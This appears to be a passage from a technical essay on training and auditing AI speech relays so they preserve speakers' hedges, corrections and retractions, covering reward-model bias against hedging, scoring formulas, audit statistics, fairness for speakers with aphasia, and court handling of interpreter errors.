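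*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) also found that every reward model it tested favoured confident responses. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias in five newer reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with the hedge. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percent.

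These experiments tested answers to questions, where the doubt belongs to whoever answers. None tested relaying another person's words. The findings probably apply to relaying too, but that is an inference. Later training also doesn't harm every expression of doubt. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that instruction tuning brought models' stated confidence closer to their real accuracy, even though it made their internal probabilities a worse guide to that accuracy.

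### Training for removal and what it costs

Some developers train models to clean up speech. *Mind the Pause* did this for Hindi, Bengali and Marathi in two stages. A small model first tagged each word of a transcript as fluent or disfluent. A language model with 3 billion parameters then learned to write the fluent sentence from the transcript and the tags. It still sometimes copied disfluent words, so the researchers added a penalty for copying them.

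At each point in the output, let *s* be the probability the model gives to words on the disfluent list, with later pieces of a split word counting for less. The penalty is −log(1 − *s*), which is close to zero when *s* is small and grows without limit as *s* approaches 1. Adding it raised BLEU by an average of 2.0 points for a Llama model and 4.7 for a Qwen model. On real Hindi conversation, the Qwen model's score rose from 84.2 to 91.1.

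A relay shouldn't borrow this penalty unchanged. The disfluent list for the worker's answer would be "I", "uh", "ten", "no" and "sorry", but the correct clean sentence starts with "I" and ends with "ten". The formula has no exception for words that the output also needs. Let *p* be the probability the model gives to "ten" at the end of "about half past ten", and let λ be the weight of the penalty relative to ordinary training at that word. The combined loss is

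−log *p* − λ log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* = 1/(1 + λ). With equal weights, training would hold the right hour at a probability of one half. Penalizing the withdrawn phrase "at ten" as a unit would avoid this conflict, but nobody seems to have tried it.

Training for one narrow task can also damage a model's other abilities. Teleki and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model to delete disfluencies, and both improved by more than 22 points on that task. Both then scored lower on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and conversational question answering, although GPT-4o-mini's drop on the last was within the margin of error. The largest drop was 0.35, for GPT-4o-mini in mathematics. The paper doesn't state the unit, but its confidence intervals make sense only if the scores are fractions, so this would be a drop of 35 percentage points. Such a loss would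 matter for a relay that has to work out whether "half past ten" is after a 10:15 limit.

Züfle and colleagues mention this risk as a reason to improve translations through prompts and decoding instead of retraining. They still conclude that closing the gap will require training that treats preserving disfluencies as a goal. No published study seems to have tested a complete recipe for a faithful relay. The five steps below combine methods that researchers have tested separately with untested proposals.

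### Step 1: Label real speech by type

Switchboard has careful labels for filled pauses, parenthetical phrases such as "you know", and edited speech. These labels are a good start but were not designed for relays. The edited class groups simple repetitions with factual corrections such as the worker's.

The labels can also mark a hedge for deletion. In one passage that Züfle and colleagues used, a speaker says "I guess not so much books", and the fluent version reads "not so much books". A model trained on such pairs will learn to delete "I guess", and a test based on the same labels will reward it for doing so.

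Labels for relays should therefore separate repetitions, corrections of wording and corrections of fact. They should mark hedges as part of the message and record whether each one expresses doubt, politeness or something the annotator can't determine. They should also link each retraction to the statement it cancels, even when the retraction comes minutes later. No corpus described here has all of these labels.

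Artificial examples take less work to produce than real ones, but they are too easy. Most of the 120,000 sentence pairs used in *Mind the Pause* were made by rules that inserted fillers, repetitions and corrections into written text. The tagger labelled every word correctly in 84 to 86 percent of hand-edited artificial sentences, but on real conversation it did so in 63 percent of sentences in Hindi, 50 percent in Marathi and 33 percent in Bengali.

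Software can do some of the labelling on real recordings. *UMAI* recovered most of the fillers that Qwen3-ASR had left out, without changing any other word, but its method couldn't recover repetitions or broken-off words. *Smooth Operators* (2025) trained a language model to turn imperfect hints into transcripts that keep disfluencies. The model's average timing error was 12 milliseconds, about half that of an earlier system. People would still have to label hedges and retractions, because their meaning depends on the conversation.

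A model can learn the wrong behavior from incomplete labels. If one collection of recordings marks coughs and another doesn't, training on both penalizes the model for omitting coughs in the first and for writing them in the second. Wagner and colleagues solved this by using separate tags for disfluencies and for sounds, and giving each recording only the tags that matched its labels. The same approach should work for a collection that marks fillers but not retractions.

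### Step 2: Write several correct outputs for each recording

A model trained on only one output per recording can't learn that the instruction matters. Wagner and colleagues had both a verbatim and a clean transcript of the same audio, and chose between them at random during training. Since the audio was identical, the model could determine which one to write only from the tag specifying the style.

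A relay needs more than two settings, because the right output also depends on what the recipient will decide. The worker's answer could provide these training examples:

| Instruction | Correct output |
|---|---|
| Write every word | "I, uh, I think he left at ten, no, sorry, about half past ten." |
| Remove disfluencies | "I think he left at about half past ten." |
| Remove disfluencies; a fee applies after 10:15 | "I think he left at about half past ten. [First said ten.]" |
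| One line for the shift report | "Left about 10:30 (worker's estimate)" |

Every correct output keeps the approximation, whatever the instruction. The training set also needs fluent recordings paired with the instruction "Write every word". If a speaker says "He left at half past ten" without hesitating, the correct output has no "uh", which teaches the model to include hesitations only where the speaker made them.

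### Step 3: Train on the instruction and output together

The model then learns to produce each output from the recording and its instruction. Researchers have tested this step with simple settings, such as a tag for verbatim transcription. When Wagner and colleagues fully trained their recognizer with tags, it reached an F1 score of 94 percent on German disfluencies, even though its verbatim training transcripts were all in English. Tags also made the output more predictable. In verbatim mode, the least similar candidate transcripts typically differed in 8 percent of their characters, compared with 15 percent without tags.

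*Reverb* (2024), from the transcription company Rev, has a single setting, from zero to one, for how verbatim a transcript is. Rev found that caption readers preferred the halfway point. In its example, the halfway version reduces "and and" to "and" but keeps "if you if you". A single scale works for captions, where the aim is to fit the words on the screen. It suits a relay less well, because a user can't set it to drop every repetition but keep every correction of fact. Separate settings for each type would allow that, but it is not yet clear whether a model can learn them all from ordinary written instructions.

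Training as little of the model as possible may be the safest way to avoid damaging its other abilities. Wagner and colleagues trained only the tags, so their model behaves exactly as before when the tags are absent. A developer could try the same with a language model, but would need to retest its reasoning if any other part changed.

### Step 4: Add pairs that differ in one hedge or retraction

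Preference pairs can teach a model which small changes ruin a good output, which fine-tuning on good outputs alone does not. Each pair contains a better and a worse output for the same source words. If the two differ in only one respect, training can't reward an incidental difference in length or style instead.

| What the speaker said | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| "I think he left at about half past ten." | "I think he left at about half past ten." | "He left at about half past ten." |
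| "He left at half past ten." | "He left at half past ten." | "I think he left at half past ten." |
| "He left at about half past ten." Later: "Forget what I told you about the courier." | "Courier: departure time withdrawn." | "Courier: left about 10:30." |

The first two rows have to appear about equally often. If the hedged version always scored higher, the model could get a perfect score by adding "I think" to everything.

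Fein and colleagues used pairs that differed only in a hedge for another purpose. They averaged a reward model's internal states for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct ones, and scaled the result to get a direction *p* that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from each new state *h*:

*h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*.

Removing the direction significantly reduced the bias against hedges in all five models, without significantly lowering their accuracy on a general benchmark. This is useful for repairing a reward model that will judge relays, but it can't replace the pairs. It makes the model less sensitive to hedging in general, whereas a relay's reward has to depend on whether the speaker hedged.

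Even a perfect reward for answering questions would be wrong for training a relay. Fein and colleagues reasonably want a direct correct answer to score higher than a hedged one. But suppose a worker estimates that the courier left at 10:30, and a camera shows that he left at exactly that time. "He left at 10:30" is true, but it is an unfaithful relay because it leaves out the worker's uncertainty. The reward should compare the output with what the speaker said, regardless of the camera footage. Nobody appears to have trained a relay on such pairs of original speech and relayed output.

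### Step 5: Score each part separately

A developer also needs a score for choosing among outputs during training. One possibility, also untested, is

*S* = *C* + *H* + *W* − *I*,

where each term runs from 0 to 1:

- *C* is the share of the speaker's final facts that the output gives correctly.
- *H* is the share of the speaker's hedges whose meaning survives, leaving out merely polite ones.
- *W* is the share of withdrawn passages that the output handles as the instruction requires.
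- *I* is the share of hedges and hesitations in the output that the speaker never expressed.

In this example, the instruction is to remove disfluencies, and the recipient doesn't need the first answer. The table's fluency ratings are invented, but they follow the usual preference for short, direct sentences.

| Measure | "He left at 10:30." | "I think he left at about half past ten." |
|---|---|---|
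| Fluency alone | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Content, *C* | 1 | 1 |
| Commitment, *H* | 0 | 1 |
| Withdrawn words, *W* | 1 | 1 |
| Invented hesitation, *I* | 0 | 0 |
| Total, *S* | 2 | 3 |

Scoring on fluency alone favors the sentence that turns an estimate into a time to the minute. Scoring with the separate terms favors the other sentence and also shows the developer what went wrong. "I think he maybe left at about half past ten" would score 2.67, because one of its three hedges is invented. If a fee depended on the first answer, both outputs in the table would lose a point for *W*, and a version that added "First said ten" would score highest.

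The equal weights are only a starting point, and averaging can hide a dangerous error. In a conversation with forty withdrawn passages, most of them trivial, reporting that a treatment was given after the speaker withdrew that statement would lower *W* by only 0.025. An output that presents any withdrawn claim as current should therefore fail outright.

A translation can keep a hedge and still change how confident the speaker sounds, because listeners in another language may interpret the hedge differently. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to give a range for how confident an AI model sounded in answers with various hedges. Italian and Hindi speakers heard more confidence in the least certain expressions than speakers of the other languages did, while Japanese speakers heard less in the most certain ones. The commitment term could compare the ranges that listeners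 in each language would give. But a language model wrote the hedges in that study, and at most ten people per language rated them, so a developer should first collect ratings of spoken hedges.

### Keeping the model's doubt apart from the speaker's

A model's uncertainty about what it heard is separate from the speaker's own uncertainty. If a lorry passes while the worker firmly says "half past ten", the model may have low confidence in the time, but adding "I think" would make the worker seem unsure. The model may also make the opposite mistake, dropping the worker's "I think" from a hesitant answer because it heard every word clearly.

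Models aren't very consistent even in expressing their own doubt. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, measured how often seven models were right when they used a phrase such as "fairly certain". The accuracy for each phrase was fairly stable within one set of questions but varied considerably between sets.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked whether the phrases at least track the models' own confidence. To measure confidence, they asked 13 models a question repeatedly and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the first, treating few contradictions as high confidence. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences in which a model used a given phrase.

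Within one task, a model's average confidence when it used a phrase predicted its confidence in new sentences with an error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across tasks, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Different phrases also had similar averages, so "probably" and "possibly" may indicate nearly the same confidence. Most models seemed to rank the phrases consistently from task to task, but partly because the rankings included the absence of a hedge as a phrase. Without it, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the largest Qwen3 model.

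A "probably" that the model adds would therefore tell the dispatcher little, even if it were clear whose word it was. It would be better to train the model to name the problem in a separate note. A developer could teach this by adding noise to some recordings of confident speakers and some of hesitant ones:

| | Clear audio | Noise over the time |
|---|---|---|
| Confident speaker | "He left at half past ten." | "He left at half past ten. [Time hard to hear.]" |
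| Hesitant speaker | "I think he left at about half past ten." | "I think he left at about half past ten. [Time hard to hear.]" |

When the training data includes all four kinds of example, noise predicts only the note and the speaker's doubt predicts only the hedge. This design is also a proposal with no published test.

### When the model keeps or adds too much

Training a model to preserve hesitations can make it copy every "um", even in a dictated message, and can also make it write hesitations that nobody said. *UMAI* estimates the probability that a filler is missing between two words and inserts one if that probability is above a threshold. It isn't a training method, but its results show the trade-off.

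| Setting on recordings of meetings | Share of real fillers in the transcript | Invented disfluencies per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR alone | 7% | 0.7 |
| Threshold of 0.95 | 44% | 1.1 |
| Threshold of 0.75 | 74% | 2.3 |
| Threshold of 0.50 | 81% | 4.3 |

In a sample of the mistakes, most of the truly invented fillers were an "uh" next to "a" or "the", which can sound similar. An invented "uh" does little harm in a meeting transcript, but in testimony it makes a firm witness seem hesitant. A court might therefore accept the higher threshold and check the recording for the fillers it misses.

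Teleki and colleagues found that models deleted disfluencies more accurately when they received about four sentences at a time instead of a whole conversation. But short passages separate late retractions from the statements they cancel. A developer could therefore train the model on short passages for fillers and self-corrections, and on whole conversations for retractions.

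## Auditing a relay

A developer who has trained a relay, or a hospital considering one, has to find out how often it drops an "about" or passes on a time the speaker took back. Speech companies usually publish a word error rate, which is nearly useless for this.

### Why word error rate misleads

Suppose someone says "I, I think we should go", and one recognizer writes every word while another writes "I think we should go". Neither has misheard anything. If the reference transcript omits the repetition, the first recognizer has added one word to a reference of five, so its error rate is 20 percent. If the reference keeps the repetition, the first has a perfect score and the second has an error rate of 17 percent for leaving out one word of six.

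Word error rate also weights every word equally. The three outputs below are scored against a clean version of the worker's answer, "I think he left at about half past ten".

| Output | Word error rate | Effect on the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| "I, uh, I think he left at about half past ten." | 22% | Almost none |
| "I think he left at half past ten." | 11% | Takes an estimate for an exact time |
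| "I think he left at about half past two." | 11% | Has the time wrong by four hours |

The harmless output has the worst score.

Differences in transcription style make up much of the error that companies and researchers report. Wagner and colleagues separated style from content by counting only the words of the clean transcript that were missing from the output. On recordings of meetings, this content loss accounted for about 40 percent of Whisper's word error rate, and style accounted for the rest. On TED talks, Whisper's error rate was 5.7 or 7.3 percent depending on the reference transcript, but its content loss was 3.8 percent with either one. Content loss is a fairer score for a recognizer, but it ignores additions, so a "maybe" that the system inserted and nobody said would count as a difference in style.

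McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024), who work for the transcription company Rev, compared its verbatim service with OpenAI's service in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*. They used both a verbatim and a clean human transcript of 16 hours of podcasts. Against the verbatim transcripts, Rev's service had an error rate of 8.0 percent and OpenAI's 11.2 percent. Against the clean transcripts, Rev's had an error rate of 12.3 percent and OpenAI's 9.6 percent. When the researchers scored only the stretches on which both transcripts agreed, both services had error rates of about 4.4 percent.

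That is a good way to compare recognizers but a poor way to audit a relay. A withdrawn "ten" normally appears only in the verbatim transcript, so a system could delete every withdrawn answer, including the ones a court needs, without changing its score. The automatic translation scores tested on the Uh-Mazing benchmark are also more useful for comparing systems than for judging a single translation.

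### Whether one transcript should be the standard

*Beyond Single Ground Truth* (Choi, Teleki and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual way of scoring speech recognizers also wrongs some speakers. This scoring treats one transcription convention as the truth, which the paper calls "reference monism". Each convention reflects people's judgment about which features of speech matter. Most benchmarks use clean transcripts, which leave out the disfluencies of someone with aphasia, although speech therapists have long had conventions that record them as meaningful.

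The researchers describe this as epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for a wrong done to someone as a knower. One form arises when a society lacks the concepts to make sense of a person's experience. Fricker's main example is sexual harassment before the 1970s, when women had no shared name for it. The concepts for understanding aphasia exist, but the people who build benchmarks don't use them.

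To measure the effect, Choi and colleagues used about nine hours of interviews with 30 people with aphasia and 29 without. Trained transcribers wrote three versions of each interview: verbatim, clean, and a legal version that keeps hedges but tidies up slips such as broken-off words. The table shows word error rates for the verbatim setting of Rev AI's second version. Within each row, only the reference transcript changes.

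| Speakers | Verbatim reference | Legal reference | Clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9.81% | 10.46% | 17.38% |
| Without aphasia | 4.03% | 5.71% | 8.76% |
| Fluent aphasia | 14.95% | 13.92% | 26.06% |
| Non-fluent aphasia | 17.53% | 19.60% | 30.44% |

The researchers recommend reporting the range of these figures, which they call WER-Range, rather than choosing one. Here it is 9.81 to 17.38 percent. They also calculate how much each group loses when an evaluator scores only against the clean reference, by subtracting the group's lowest error rate under any of the three conventions from its error rate against that reference. The loss is 4.73 percentage points for people without aphasia and 12.91 for people with non-fluent aphasia. The researchers treat the difference, 8.18 points, as a measure of the injustice.

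However, the penalty depends on the system as well as the reference. With Rev AI's clean setting, the gap between people with non-fluent aphasia and people without aphasia was 10.72 points against the clean reference and 19.84 against the verbatim one, the reverse of the pattern in the table. Any mismatch between the output's style and the reference's style penalizes disfluent speakers more, because they produce more of the words that the two styles treat differently. Even when the researchers scored each Rev AI setting against its own style, the gap was between 10.7 and 16.8 points. This remaining gap comes from the software recognizing aphasic speech badly, and changing the reference would not remove it.

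It is also debatable whom a bad score harms. An error rate measures the software's performance, and the six people with aphasia whom Mei and colleagues asked about transcripts all preferred the cleanest version. If a system writes out every "um", a poor score against a clean reference is a useful warning to people with that preference, and judging the system by its most favourable reference would hide the problem. The argument is more convincing for a speech therapist, who needs the disfluencies and may find that every published score improves when a system removes them.

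A company might object that its product needs one standard, because it can't show viewers three sets of captions and an engineer has to decide whether a new version is good enough to release. Choi and colleagues reply that the product can still have a single style, because they propose adding references only for testing. The main cost is making several transcripts of each test recording, which has to be done only once. A company could start with 10 to 20 percent of its recordings and add more if the results vary widely between conventions. At the very least, it can write "15 percent (clean)" instead of "15 percent" at no cost.

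A range of error rates may not tell an engineer whether to release a system. If the limit for release is 12 percent, a range of 9.81 to 17.38 percent neither passes nor fails. Averaging the results wouldn't help either, since ranges of 10 to 14 and 5 to 19 have the same midpoint. A company should therefore choose one standard for each use before testing, and publish the other results, with labels, for customers with other uses. A narrow range isn't a sign of quality. CrisperWhisper had the narrowest range of the seven settings tested, but its error rates were between 26 and 31 percent.

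The NER model is a standard designed for live captioning. The GALMA Observatory, a Spanish research group on media accessibility, explains that assessors using it don't penalize a captioner for deleting repetitions and fillers. They deduct 0.25, 0.5 or 1 point for each error, depending on how serious it is, and captions should reach 98 percent accuracy. A 500-word passage with ten 1-point errors could therefore just pass. That may be tolerable for a television programme, but not for a conversation about medication.

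### Testing with pairs

An auditor can learn more from pairs of inputs that differ in a single marker. If the relay is faithful, its two outputs differ only as that marker requires.

| Without the marker | With the marker | What should change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| "He left at half past ten." | "He left at about half past ten." | The time becomes approximate |
| "He left at half past ten." | "I think he left at half past ten." | The claim becomes less certain |
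| "He left at half past ten." | "He left at, uh, half past ten." | Nothing in a clean relay; an "uh" in a verbatim one |
| "He left at half past ten." | "He left at ten, no, sorry, half past ten." | The current time stays the same |
| "He left at half past ten." | The same, and later "Forget what I told you about the courier." | No departure time is current |
| "We close at ten." | "No, sorry, we close at ten." (refusing a later appointment) | The refusal appears |

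The last pair catches software that deletes every "no, sorry" without checking whether it introduces a correction.

*VocalBench-DF* (2025), a test of speech models, contains useful patterns for writing such pairs. It takes clean questions and adds material that should not affect the answer. In one pattern, a question about the capital of Italy comes before one about the capital of France, with "No, wait, I mean" in between. In another, irrelevant sentences follow the question, and then the speaker asks for the answer to what they said at the beginning. An auditor can similarly vary the distance between a statement and its retraction, from the same sentence to the next turn to ten minutes later.

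Corrections need their own tests because a system can handle hesitations well and corrections badly. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tested six voice agents that carry out tasks for a caller. All six handled fillers reasonably well, but when callers corrected themselves, the best system, GPT-Realtime, succeeded in only 59 percent of scenarios, and a cascade of separate components succeeded in 18 percent. The agents tended to commit to a detail before the correction arrived, as live interpreting systems do.

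*Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) found a similar problem when users cancelled a request while the agent was still working on it. GPT Live reported all the results that users still wanted in 90 percent of these cases, but left out the cancelled result in only 40 percent. An auditor who checked only whether the wanted results arrived would have missed the second problem.

The same person should record both halves of a pair, at the same pace and in the same room, so that the marker is the only real difference. Several people should record each pair, since one voice may suit the recognizer. The auditor should also run every input a few times, because some systems produce different outputs from the same audio. The auditor should keep the pairs away from the developer so that nobody can train on them.

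Pairs show how a marker changes the output, but not how often a problem will occur in use. To estimate that, the auditor also needs a random sample of real conversations, with every hedge, correction and retraction labelled by hand.

### Five results to report separately

The training score in the previous section added several qualities together so that a developer could compare outputs. An audit should score each one separately, because someone deciding whether to use the system needs to know which kind of error it makes.

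| Result | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges kept | Hedges whose meaning survives | Hedges that limit a claim or the speaker's confidence |
| Hedges invented | Firm statements that come out hedged | Firm statements |
| Withdrawn values passed on as current | Outputs that present the withdrawn value as still standing | Corrections and retractions |
| Replacements lost | Outputs without the corrected value | Corrections that have a replacement |
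| Change in perceived certainty | Statements that sound more certain, and those that sound less certain | Statements that recipients rated |

Suppose the worker says "ten, no, sorry, about half past ten". If the AI relays this as "He left at ten", it passes on the withdrawn time and loses the replacement. "He left at ten, about half past ten" includes the replacement but presents both times as current. "He left this morning" leaves out both times. A developer would look for a different fault in each case, but couldn't tell the cases apart from a single count of "corrections handled wrongly".

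The auditor has to match each hedge in the output to one in the original instead of comparing totals. If a relay drops four hedges and invents four others, the totals are equal despite eight errors. A total can also hide a change in the kind of hedge. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos and found that summaries contained less hedging overall than the originals, with fewer conversational hedges but more formal ones. A similar change in a meeting assistant's output might look like an improvement to an auditor who counted only formal hedges such as "suggests".

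Counting words can't show how certain the speaker seems to a recipient, so the auditor has to ask people. If the original and the relay are in the same language, people can compare them without being told which is which, on a five-point scale like the one Belem and colleagues used. If the languages differ, separate groups should rate the original and the relay, as in Hale's experiment with Spanish and English speakers, because a person who has heard the original can no longer judge the relay as a recipient would.

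If *c* is the average rating on a scale from 0 to 1, the change for each statement is

δ = *c*(relay) − *c*(original).

The average of δ can be close to zero even if the relay strengthens half of the statements and weakens the other half. An auditor should report how many statements the relay strengthened, how many it weakened, and by how much. The raters will rarely agree exactly, so it helps to decide beforehand how large a difference must be to count as a change.

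A human comparison also makes the results easier to interpret. When Belem and colleagues applied their test to science news written by people, 24 percent of the sentences differed in certainty from the original finding, versus 44 to 75 percent for the five models in the comparison. The journalists had other aims besides preserving certainty, so the comparison is rough. An auditor can give the relay and a professional interpreter or note-taker the same recordings and score both in the same way.

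### How many tests are enough

Suppose a relay keeps 150 of 200 hedges, or 75 percent. The standard error of a proportion *p* from *n* independent tests is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 3.1 percentage points here. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 75 percent, from about 69 to 81 percent.

An audit that finds no leaked retractions needs a different calculation. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no leaks in 300 tests is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent, so a perfect result in 300 tests is still consistent with a true rate of about 1 in 100. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same upper limit. A hospital whose patients correct or withdraw something 20,000 times a year could still have about 200 leaked retractions a year. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 by the same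 standard takes about 3,000 tests without a leak.

Published tests are often much smaller. All six scores for self-corrections in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* are multiples of 1/17, which suggests that each system faced only 17 scenarios. If so, GPT-Realtime succeeded in 10, and the confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 36 to 78 percent. That would be good evidence that GPT-Realtime often fails, but little evidence that it is better than the runner-up, which succeeded in 8.

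To compare two relays, an auditor should give them the same inputs and count the hedges that only one of them keeps. Suppose relay A keeps 150 of 200 hedges and relay B keeps 160. If B kept 12 that A lost, and A kept 2 that B lost, two equally good relays would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1 percent of the time. If the split were 30 to 20, they would do so about 20 percent of the time, so B's lead could easily be luck.

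These calculations assume that every test is independent, which is wrong if a few people supplied most of the hedges. Let *m* be the number of hedges per speaker and ρ a measure, from 0 to 1, of how similar the results for one speaker are. The tests are then worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If five speakers supply 40 hedges each and ρ is 0.1, the 200 hedges are worth about 41, and the interval widens to between 62 and 88 percent. With 100 speakers and two hedges each, they are worth about 182. More speakers therefore help much more than longer recordings.

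### Languages, accents and speech disorders

A relay can work well on average but badly for a particular group. Mei and colleagues found that Whisper ranked third of six services for people with anomic aphasia, the mild form, but last for people with global aphasia. The ranking also depended on how the researchers cleaned the transcripts before scoring. Whisper did significantly better than Amazon's service with minimal cleaning, but significantly worse when they removed fillers, fragments and repetitions.

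Auditors should report results separately for each language and direction of translation, for the expected users' main accents, and for people who stutter or have aphasia. They should also measure how much of each recording is silence. In Mei and colleagues' analysis, recordings with 30 percentage points more silence had error rates about 7 points higher, which is roughly the effect of having aphasia. After allowing for aphasia, age and recording conditions, error rates were still about 5 points higher for African American speakers than for white speakers.

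An auditor testing a relay on African American English should have someone who speaks the dialect check the reference transcript. Otherwise, the relay may lose points for keeping what the speaker said. In *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024), several professional transcripts of the same recordings differed enough to change the error rate.

Results quickly become less precise when a sample is divided into groups. If the 200 hedges come from eight groups of 25, a result of 75 percent in one group has an interval of about 58 to 92 percent. Mei and colleagues had 97 recordings of people with global aphasia, but from only 12 speakers. Testing 200 hedges for every combination of four languages, three accents in each and three kinds of speech would take 7,200 hedges. Few auditors can test that many, so they should start with the groups that are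 likely to use the relay and those an error would harm most.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an auditor checks 20 groups at the usual 5 percent significance level and there are no real differences, on average one group will still look unusual. The best response to a surprising result is to test that group again with new recordings.

### Who can judge the output

For translation, the best judges are people fluent in both languages who hear the original audio. At least two should judge each output independently, without knowing which system produced it. They can't replace recipients, though, because a judge who has heard the speaker say "about" may read an approximation into a translation that lacks one.

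A company without bilingual reviewers may try back-translation, in which a second system translates the output back into the original language so that someone can compare the two versions. This catches some errors. If "I think he left at about half past ten" comes back as "He left at 10:30", the speaker's uncertainty has been lost, although the error may be in the back-translation.

Two mistakes can also cancel out in back-translation. If an English speaker says "half ten" for 10:30 and the relay translates it word for word, a German dispatcher hears 9:30. If the second system then translates the German word for word, "half ten" comes back intact. The literal Chinese translation of "you know" that Ding found in live interpreting would also come back as good English. Back-translation is therefore an easy way to find outputs that need a closer look, but a clean result doesn't show that the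 relay is accurate.

Language models can judge far more outputs than people can, but their biases may affect the result. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) asked five models to mark answers as right or wrong against a reference answer. A small Llama model accepted 95 percent of GPT-4's correct answers when they contained no hedge, but only 48 percent when they expressed doubt. A larger Llama model's acceptance rate dropped only from 95 to 92 percent, and the hedges didn't sway human judges. In an audit, a judge like the small model might prefer the relays that had removed the speaker's doubt.

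Those models are old, and newer ones have improved in some ways. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), this year's model judges are hardly affected by the order of two answers, which used to be their best-known bias. But an answer's sentiment and signs of authority still affect them as much as they affected older judges. An auditor therefore can't assume that the bias against hedges has disappeared too.

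GPT-5.4-mini, the judge Belem and colleagues used, is a reasonable substitute for one more human rater, but not for the average of a large group. Its correlation with the average human opinion was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical rater. The researchers showed it each pair of texts in both orders and counted a tie if its preference reversed. They compared the model with people only on English science and radiology sentences, so an auditor who wants to use it on interpreted Spanish should repeat the comparison on that material.

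A simple way to check a judge is to plant errors. The auditor takes faithful relays, deletes "about" from some of them by hand, and sees which ones the judge flags. Let *d* be the share of planted losses that it catches and *f* the share of faithful relays that it wrongly flags. If it then flags a share *r* of the real outputs, the true share of losses is approximately

(*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

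If a judge catches 70 percent of losses, wrongly flags 4 percent of faithful relays and flags 20 percent of real outputs, the estimated true loss rate is about 24 percent. People should still check a sample of the unflagged outputs, because planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

Only the speaker can say whether "I think" was doubt or politeness, or whether "ten" was a slip of the tongue. Auditors should ask soon after the recording, before the speaker forgets. Some speakers need help to take part, and Mei and colleagues trained in a method of supported conversation before interviewing people with aphasia. But speakers are poor judges of how a translation sounds in a language they don't know, and they may prefer a version that makes them sound more confident than they were. Auditors should therefore ask speakers what they meant and recipients what they understood.

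### After release

An audit covers a system only as it was on the day of the test. Google, for example, has since released two newer models to replace the one that Mei and colleagues tested. A company should run the pairs again whenever it or a supplier changes the speech recognizer, the language model or the instructions, since a small change to a prompt can turn a hedged summary into a definite one.

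A company that runs a relay should also keep checking real conversations. It can't rely on complaints, because recipients can't tell when a hedge has been removed. In Britain, viewers' complaints about live captions led the regulator, Ofcom, to measure the captions directly. *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English* describes the resulting assessment, which covered the accuracy, delay, speed and amount of shortening in 78,000 captions between 2013 and 2015. A relay company could have bilingual reviewers check a random sample of conversations every month. It should keep these results separate from those for conversations chosen because they looked suspicious. Suspicious conversations are useful for finding faults, but including them would make faults seem more common than they are.

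Courts have long dealt with disputes about what an interpreter said, and a recording of the original makes these much easier to settle. According to Norton Tooby's *Criminal Defense of Immigrants*, an interpreter who can see the recorder will probably also take more care.

Without a recording, a challenge depends on someone in the courtroom noticing the error. According to the Alaska Court System, the defence has grounds for appeal only if it makes a timely and specific objection and gives the trial court proof that the problem harmed its case. But a lawyer who speaks only English can't tell that the interpreter dropped a "probably". Loyola University New Orleans' *Challenging Interpreter Competence* therefore strongly suggests that a worried lawyer hire a second interpreter to monitor the first. If that isn't possible, the lawyer can ask the court to record the interpreted parts and include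 the recording in the court record.

Even defendants who object to interpreting errors may gain little. In the New York case *People v Chowdhury*, a defendant asked for a mistrial over alleged translation errors. The trial judge refused but offered to reopen the questioning of the witness, which the defendant did not accept. The appeal court upheld the refusal, noting that the defendant had not asked for a new interpreter either. *Errors in Interpretation* (1993), a law review article, found that appeal courts overwhelmingly upheld convictions despite harmful interpreting errors, and concluded that the review procedure was inadequate.

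Courts have reason to insist on early objections, because repeating a question during a trial is much easier than repeating the trial. A company that runs an AI relay has much less reason to set such a deadline. It can keep the audio for as long as someone might act on the relayed words or dispute them, if the speakers know about the recording and the law allows it. Where recording isn't acceptable, as in some medical conversations, a human interpreter could listen in on a sample of calls, with the speakers' permission.

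The company should mark corrected answers where recipients can see the marks. It should also log the edits recipients don't see, such as deleted fillers, so a reviewer can later check whether the software removed a filler "uh" or an "uh-huh" that meant yes.

Speakers and recipients both need a way to report an error. Suppose the worker sees the shift report and objects, "I said about half past ten." Someone who understands the worker's language should compare the recording with the report. If the worker is right, the company should send the correction to everyone who received the original line, including any software agent that has used the time in a negotiation. If the recording is unclear, the dispatcher can ask the worker again, as the judge in New York offered to do with the witness. The company should then add the sentence to its test pairs, with and without "about", so that the next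 version must relay both correctly.
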